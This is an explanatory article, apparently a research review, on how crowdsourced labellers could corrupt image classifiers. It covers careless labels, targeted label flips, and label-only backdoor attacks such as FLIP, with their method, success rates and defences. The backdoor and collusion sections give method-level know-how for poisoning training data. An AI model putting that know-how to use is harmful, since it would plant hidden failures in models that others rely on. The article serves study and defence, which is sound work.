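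Developers can also reduce memorisation by using a pretrained model and leaving most of it unchanged. Suppose the model summarises each image in 512 numbers and the developer trains only a final layer that turns these into ten class probabilities. That layer has 5,130 adjustable numbers, far too few to store 50,000 arbitrary labels. Prompt learning similarly adapts a model that links pictures with text by adjusting a short piece of input, and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this approach may be robust to false labels, but notes that research on it is still limited.

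Pretraining can also make a crowd more powerful, because the developer then needs fewer labels. A thousand false labels are less than 0.1% of ImageNet's training set, but 20% of a set of 5,000 images.

### A crowd that answers at random

People who choose evenly among the classes add, on average, the same number of answers to each, so they cannot change which class leads, however many of them there are. If they supply a fraction *r* of the answers, the correct class's lead over every other class shrinks to 1 − *r* of its original size. With two classes, a random answer is wrong half the time, so η is *r*/2, and the number of images needed grows as 1/(1 − *r*)². The developer would have to pay for about 1.6 times as many images if 20% of the answers were random, and four times as many if half were, but the model would still be sound.

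Wei and colleagues' data may include a natural example of careless labeling. They had split CIFAR-10 at random into ten batches of 5,000 images, so the batches should have been about equally difficult. But single answers were wrong 25% of the time in the third batch and 13% in the fifth. The researchers suspect that more people submitted poor work on the third. Random clicks in about 15% of the third batch's answers would explain the whole difference. Majority voting with three votes per image reduced the error rates to 10.8% and 7.1%, removing more than two-thirds of the gap.

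Real people are unlikely to spread their answers so evenly. A bored labeller may click the first option every time, much as the fast deceivers in Gadiraju and colleagues' survey pasted the same text. These answers all go to one class, so they would outnumber the correct answers at the same share as colluders' votes would. They are also easy to detect, and Wei and colleagues blocked workers only for answering in fixed patterns.

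Random answers do the most damage to rare classes of image. Errors can cancel out across the hundreds of labels in a common class, but an unusual animal may appear in only five photographs, so a few careless labels can determine what the model learns about it.

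## Training experiments with labels chosen to do damage

Careless labellers make mistakes wherever a picture confuses them, but an attacker can choose which labels to falsify. In one experiment, 500 well-chosen false labels had nearly the same effect as 5,000 picked at random.

Some attackers want to make the model less accurate on everything. Others want it to fail on one class, one group of people or one particular image. Others want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a pattern the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. The clean accuracy of a model with a backdoor is the share of ordinary test images it classifies correctly, and its attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that it puts in the attacker's chosen class. In all the work below except one piece of theory, the attacker replaces correct labels with wrong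 ones, known as label flips, and leaves the training images unchanged.

### Lower accuracy on everything

The choice of which labels to flip matters even in a simple model. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, draws a boundary between two classes and gives each training image a score, which is positive if the image lies on the side that matches its label. The penalty is zero for a score of 1 or more and rises by one for every point below 1. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the score, so the penalty rises from 0.5 to 1.5 for an image near the boundary with a score of 0.5, and from 0 to 6 for a very clear image with a score of 5. Mislabelling the clearest images therefore disturbs the model most, but honest labellers agree on those images, so false votes on them are the most likely to be outvoted.

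El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, report that earlier label-only attacks usually required control of at least 85% of the labels or access to the developer's validation images. The attackers also had to train many trial models. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi asked what an attacker could do with far fewer labels. In their setting, several workers supply training data in every round, and a malicious worker may flip some of the labels in its own share.

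The attacker can see the model, and for each image under its control works out which wrong label would push training furthest off course. In the simplest model they tested, the gain from changing an image's label from *y* to *c* is

⟨*g*_c, *x*⟩ − ⟨*g*_y, *x*⟩.

Here *x* is the image as a list of numbers, and *g*_c is the gradient for class *c*, which honest training is about to subtract from that class's weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A large first term means that honest training is about to lower the image's score for class *c*. So the attacker picks the label whose score is about to fall fastest, then flips the labels of the images with the largest gains until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this opposes the honest gradient as much as possible in any single round, but not that it does the most damage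 over the whole of training.

These flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10's small photographs. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi write that altering 5% of the labels can be enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The attack also worked on a small neural network, and still worked when the server combined the workers' contributions using a median or trimmed mean instead of an average.

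Few crowds could copy this attack, because the attacker sees the model's current state and chooses new labels to flip in every round, whereas a labeller answers once, usually before training begins. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who can't see the model could train a stand-in on the images it can see, though this would presumably work less well.

Another result does apply to crowds. An attacker can change 5% of all labels by controlling 10% of them and flipping half, or by controlling 50% and flipping a tenth. For the same number of flipped labels, wider control often did more damage because it gave the attacker more images to choose from. By the same reasoning, many labellers who each lie rarely could do more harm than a few who lie constantly, and control items are less likely to catch those who lie rarely.

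### Errors on one class or one image

The clearest figures on damage to a single class come from a crude attack that Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) used as a baseline for their own in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They picked trucks at random from CIFAR-10's training images, relabelled them "deer", and trained a ResNet-32, a fairly small network, ten times on each version of the training set. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so if accuracy on the other classes didn't change, each point of overall accuracy lost would mean ten points lost on trucks.

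| Trucks relabelled "deer" | Share of all trucks | Clean accuracy | Loss on trucks, if no other class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | – |
| 500 | 10% | 91.7% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 20% | 91.0% | 14 points |
| 2,500 | 50% | 87.6% | 47 points |
| 5,000 | 100% | 83.0% | 94 points |

With 1,000 false labels, a developer who checked only overall accuracy would see it fall by 1.4 points and might not be concerned, although the model could be misclassifying one more truck in seven. By the simple argument about majorities, there should be little damage until half the trucks have the wrong label. The steady decline probably occurs because the model memorises the false labels.

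An attacker may care about only one image. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) asked how much error such an attacker can force on a test image by changing a fraction η of the training examples after seeing that image. The answer depends on *d*, the largest number of images that the learner's candidate rules can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that the best learner's error is on the order of *d*η if one of the rules is perfect. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that if none is perfect, the error above the unavoidable minimum is on the order of √(*d*η). For *d* = 1 and η = 1%, these are roughly 1% and 10%, ignoring constants.

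Honest disagreement among labellers helps the attacker. Chornomaz and colleagues explain the second result with a coin whose bias the learner has to guess from past tosses. When the coin is nearly fair, changing a few recorded tosses can alter which side seems more likely. Much the same is true of an ambiguous photograph that honest labellers call "cat" about half the time. The adversary in the theorem may replace whole examples, but in the coin version it needs to change only labels.

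The formula offers no reassurance about neural networks. Zhang and colleagues' networks could reproduce 50,000 random labels, which suggests a *d* of at least that order. If η is 1%, *d*η is then about 500. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any error rate. But the theorem describes the worst possible data, and ordinary photographs may be much harder to attack.

### A backdoor planted through labels alone

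Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to some training images and relabelling them as the target class, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. Labellers can't alter the images, but Jha and colleagues showed that changing the labels alone can plant a backdoor. Their attack, called FLIP, can work even when the developer collected the photographs personally.

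Ideally, the attacker would choose the labels that maximise

(attack success rate) + λ × (clean accuracy)

in the fully trained model, where λ sets how much clean accuracy matters. Solving this directly would mean working backwards through the whole of training, which takes far too much computing. FLIP instead looks for labels that make training on clean images resemble training on images with the trigger.

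The attacker first trains an "expert" model in the usual way for a backdoor. In the main experiment, that meant adding copies of all 5,000 truck photographs with the trigger on them and the label "deer". The attacker saves the expert's adjustable numbers at intervals. Starting from one of these saved states, θ, a program takes one training step on a batch that includes trucks with the trigger, arriving at θ′. It then goes back to θ and takes a step on the same batch with the clean photographs restored and with labels it can adjust, arriving at φ′. It changes the labels to reduce

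‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two results, relative to the length of the first step. If that distance were zero at every step, training on clean photographs with these labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly.

At this stage each label is a mixture of classes, such as 60% truck and 40% deer. Finally, to turn the mixtures back into ordinary labels, the attacker ranks the images by how far some wrong class outweighs the true one and flips the labels of as many top-ranked images as the budget allows.

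The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for three triggers. The last column is for the striped trigger used with the crude attack, which relabels random trucks.

| False labels (of 50,000) | Faint stripes | Small patch in each corner | Three altered pixels | Random trucks, faint stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% | – |
| 300 | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | – |
| 500 | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
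| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |

With 1,000 false labels and the striped trigger, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The crude attack needed false labels on all 5,000 truck images to reach a 94.9% success rate, which left the model hardly able to recognise trucks.

The selected photographs have no obvious feature in common. Jha and colleagues tried relabelling the trucks that most resembled the striped pattern pixel by pixel. Relabelling 1,000 of them gave an attack success rate of 17.9%, hardly better than relabelling random trucks. A group of people therefore couldn't carry out FLIP by looking at the pictures and following a rule. Somebody would have to run the program, which takes under an hour on one graphics processor, and give the others a list of images and labels.

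The attacker must also be able to put the trigger on images once the model is in use. The stripes change each colour value by at most about 6 levels out of 255. They are easy to add to a file before uploading it, but would be much harder to add to a real truck in front of a camera.

### What the attacker needs to know

In their main experiment, Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training images, the type of network and how the developer will train it. The attack can still work when the attacker plans the labels with a different network. With 1,000 labels flipped, those planned with a ResNet-32 gave 86.9% attack success on a larger ResNet-18, compared with 81.2% for those planned with a ResNet-18. Success on a third network, VGG-19, was lower, at about 48% whichever network the attacker used for planning.

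The attack was much weaker against a pretrained model. When the developer took a large network already trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on the corrupted labels, the attack succeeded 31.1% of the time with 1,000 flipped labels and 40.2% with 1,500. A 40% failure rate is still serious for a model that seems to work well, with 94.3% accuracy on clean images.

Access to the training images made the most difference. An attacker who had a random fifth of them, and could flip labels only in that fifth, reached 15.7% with 1,000 flips, no better than relabelling random trucks. An attacker with two-fifths of the images reached 62.5%, and one with four-fifths reached 96.6%.

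Jha and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-100, where 1,000 label flips gave about 82%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where 1,500 gave 57%. All three datasets contain only very small pictures, so these results don't show how many flips the attack would need against a model trained on full-sized photographs.

### Triggers already in the pictures

FLIP teaches the model a pattern that none of the training images contains. In other attacks, the attacker picks a feature that some of the images already have and relabels those images as the target class. For instance, if every photograph taken on a cloudy day were labeled "frog", a model might learn to call any cloudy scene a frog.

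*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a feature that people would not notice. A program multiplies the pixel values in a three-by-three square at the bottom right of each CIFAR-10 photograph by random weights and adds the results. The attacker then labels the 5% of images with the highest totals "frog". About a tenth of these should already be frogs, which leaves about 2,250 false labels. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker can choose new pictures that already have a high total, or raise the total of any picture by slightly changing its corner.

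| Training images and network | Success on pictures that already have the feature | Success on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

An untrained network guessing among ten classes would score about 10%. A network trained on correct labels would presumably score even lower, because the test leaves out pictures that really belong to the target class. The method requires no knowledge of the developer's network, and choosing the labels takes only simple arithmetic. But it is weaker than FLIP and needs more than twice as many false labels. Developers often crop, flip or distort training images at random to get more use out of them, and elaborate versions of this practice could disrupt the pattern, according to the 2024 paper. The paper includes no test of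 methods for detecting the false labels. Counting errors by pairs of classes might well reveal them, because they move images from all the other classes into a single one.

An attack from 2023 comes closer to what people could do unaided, because labellers could recognise its trigger at a glance. The attack, described in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, applies to datasets in which each photograph has several labels. The trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker falsifies the labels of training images that contain all of them. Jha and colleagues note that the resulting model can miss an object that is present or detect one that isn't. To use the trigger, the attacker has to wait for a suitable scene or arrange one, because there is no pattern to add to a picture. In datasets with one label per image, the method amounts to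 relabelling random images from one class, which is the crude attack in the table above.

### Finding the false labels

Jha and colleagues tested three defences against FLIP. Each looks for a group of images whose features, the numbers a network computes just before its final answer, stand apart from the rest. Two of the defences did little to stop the striped or corner-patch triggers. The third, SPECTRE, reduced the attack success rate for stripes to 1.7% when the attack used 1,500 false labels. Two of FLIP's three inventors had also helped develop SPECTRE, so an independent test was useful.

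Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 false labels. The striped trigger had an attack success rate of 99.7%, close to the published 99.8%. The patch trigger reached only 32.4%, compared with a published 99.9%. However, Dey and Islam ran the patch test only once and put the patch in one corner of the image, while Jha and colleagues had used all four. The low figure suggests that the attack depends on details of the trigger, but given these differences it is not strictly a failed replication. Dey and Islam based their conclusions about defences on the striped trigger alone.

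Dey and Islam mainly asked where a defender should look for false labels. A simple check finds the 20 training images whose features are most similar to those of a given image and counts how many have a different label. A truck labelled "deer" should have neighbours labelled "truck". They measure such checks by AUROC, the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A check that is no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

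They ran this check on dogs relabelled as cats, each time with features from a different network.

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the corrupted labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public model trained on pictures without labels | 0.967 |
| Network trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The first network had learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats, so their features had become similar to those of real cats, and comparing them with their neighbours no longer exposed them. The last row is for comparison only, since a defender with the correct labels would have nothing to look for. It shows that features from this type of network are good enough to find the mislabelled images, and that training on false labels spoils those features.

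#### Deleting images and retraining

Dey and Islam then deleted suspicious images and retrained the network. Their best check compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for every class, and marks the image as suspicious if another class fits better than its labeled class. The table compares this check with SPECTRE, using averages over three training runs.

| False labels | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
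|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly trucks as "deer" | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Mostly trucks as "deer" | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Mostly trucks as "deer" | Class averages | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Mostly dogs as "cat" | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Mostly dogs as "cat" | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Mostly dogs as "cat" | Class averages | 2,728 (5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

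SPECTRE protects the truck class, as Jha and colleagues had reported, but to catch 90% of the false labels it deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the class-average check deleted 69. SPECTRE would do considerably better if someone specified which class the attacker was targeting. It also needs a network trained on the suspect labels, so the developer has to train twice. Computing DINOv2's features adds only about 8% to the computation needed to train once.

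Neither defence fully prevented striped dogs from being classified as cats. A network trained on correct labels also called 6.1% of the striped dogs cats, so some of the remaining 24.3% is ordinary misclassification, and the rest is due to the backdoor. Two other pairs of similar classes gave almost the same result, with 24.6% for cars relabelled as trucks and 24.4% for cats relabelled as dogs.

Dey and Islam can partly predict which classes are hard to protect. For each pair of classes, they count the images of one class that could be given the other class's label without conflicting with the labels of most neighbouring images. The count is zero for trucks labelled as deer and 265 for dogs labelled as cats. It is zero for 29 of the 90 possible pairs, but of those 29 they tested only trucks and deer by training a network. The attack is hardest to remove when the classes resemble each other,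 which is also when honest labellers' votes are easiest to overturn.

#### Good detection scores and bad models

A high AUROC did not guarantee a safe model. On the dogs, confident learning, the method auditors used to find errors in ImageNet, had an AUROC of 0.959 with DINOv2 features, slightly higher than the class-average check's 0.951. But after deletion and retraining, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with confident learning, against 25.7% with the class-average check in the same comparison.

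A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that all 1,500 false labels look more suspicious than 96% of the 48,500 true ones, but less suspicious than the other 4%. The AUROC is high, at 0.96, but 1,940 correctly labelled images rank above every false label. A developer who deletes the 2,728 most suspicious images therefore removes only 788 false labels and leaves 712. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, 500 false labels were enough for an attack success rate of 87%.

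#### Attackers who know about the check

Dey and Islam also gave the attacker a copy of the defender's program and limited it to label flips that looked innocent. The class-average check, which had been the best until then, found 1.4% of the false labels chosen to evade it. The cruder neighbour count found 58.5% of the same labels. For a given level of suspicion, the attacker could place 579 false labels that passed the class-average check but only five that passed the neighbour count.

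Deleting 5% of the data lowered such an attacker's success on the dogs by only four or five points, but evading detection had already made the attack much less effective. Success after deletion was between about 14% and 24%, so without deletion it was at most about 29%, compared with 94.7% for the attacker who made no attempt to hide.

That comparison probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. The attacker only chose among flips that FLIP had already proposed, rather than replanning the whole attack to evade detection. Dey and Islam say they do not claim to resist a determined adversary. They tested one dataset, one type of network and one number of false labels. DINOv2 had learned from web pictures much like those in CIFAR-10, so the check might fail on medical scans or satellite images.

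### Guarantees

Defences like these can fail against new attacks, so some researchers look for certificates instead. A certificate guarantees that an attacker could flip any labels, up to a stated number, without changing how the model classifies a given image. Dey and Islam cite exact certificates for some types of neural network.

To get such a guarantee, a developer can split 50,000 training images into 250 groups of 200 without looking at their labels, train a separate model on each group by a fixed procedure, and classify each new image by the models' most common prediction. A false label can affect only the model trained on its group. Suppose 160 models classify an image as a truck and 90 as a deer. Each false label can switch at most one model from truck to deer, which reduces the lead of 70 by two. So 34 false labels cannot change the result, wherever the attacker puts them.

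Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only 200 images. A guarantee against FLIP's 1,000 false labels would require more than 2,000 groups even if every model agreed, which would leave fewer than 25 images per group. A network trained from scratch would learn very little from 25 images, though a model that starts from pretrained features can learn something. The guarantee also means only that the false labels can't change the answer most models give, which may already be wrong because of honest labellers' mistakes.

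### From votes to trained models

In all these experiments, the attacker controls the final labels. Jha and colleagues present crowdsourcing as a reason to worry about FLIP and write that colluding labellers could easily go unnoticed, but their attacker doesn't have to outvote other labellers. Wei and colleagues did collect people's answers and train a network on them, but their workers were careless, not hostile. One can estimate the effect of a hostile crowd by calculating how many final labels it could change, then using the experiments above to judge how those changes would affect the network.

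If a platform collects one answer for each of 50,000 images and assigns the images at random, colluding labellers with 2% of the votes can falsify 1,000 labels, as many as FLIP needed. But they would be assigned only about 20 of the 1,000 images FLIP would choose, even if they had a list of them. If they instead relabelled every truck they saw as a deer, they would change about 100 labels. In Jha and colleagues' tests, even 500 such changes gave an attack success rate of less than 8%.

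With five answers per image and a majority vote, the group must cast at least three of the five to impose a false label. If honest labellers never make mistakes, a group with 2% of the votes does this on about 4 images in 50,000, and a group with 10% does it on about 430. If honest labellers are right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a 2% share adds about 255 false labels. A guarantee that holds for up to 34 false labels would cover the 4 but not the 255.

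In Jha and colleagues' test with partial access, the attacker could flip labels only in a random part of the dataset. A group on a platform with random assignment is in a similar position, so we can use the test to estimate what share of the votes the group would need for a backdoor. For each fraction of the images, the table gives the vote share the group needs to decide those labels, again assuming that honest labellers are always right, and the attack success that Jha and colleagues measured with 1,500 flips.

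| Images whose labels the group decides | Votes needed, one answer per image | Votes needed, five answers per image | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 45% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 98.5% |

A group would therefore need about two-fifths of all the votes to create a reliable backdoor, even if each image received only one answer. It might need somewhat fewer if the images were public, because it could then use the whole collection to plan the attack.

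Most of this protection disappears if labellers can choose their images. Three votes on each of FLIP's 1,000 images come to 3,000 votes, or 1.2% of the 250,000 the platform collects. The corner-patch trigger needed only 300 false labels for a success rate of 95%, so 900 votes would be enough. Three accounts run by one script could supply them.

A platform that lets people choose only a topic falls somewhere in between. Trucks are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a group that spent 5% of all the votes on trucks would hold half the votes on that class and could decide the labels of about half its images. In Jha and colleagues' crude attack, relabelling half the trucks as deer gave an attack success rate of 42.9%, and the model may have misclassified nearly half of ordinary trucks. The group would only need to agree to call trucks deer, without using a program or a list. A yes-or-no format would prevent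 this attack, because a false "no" removes a truck from the dataset without labelling it as a deer.
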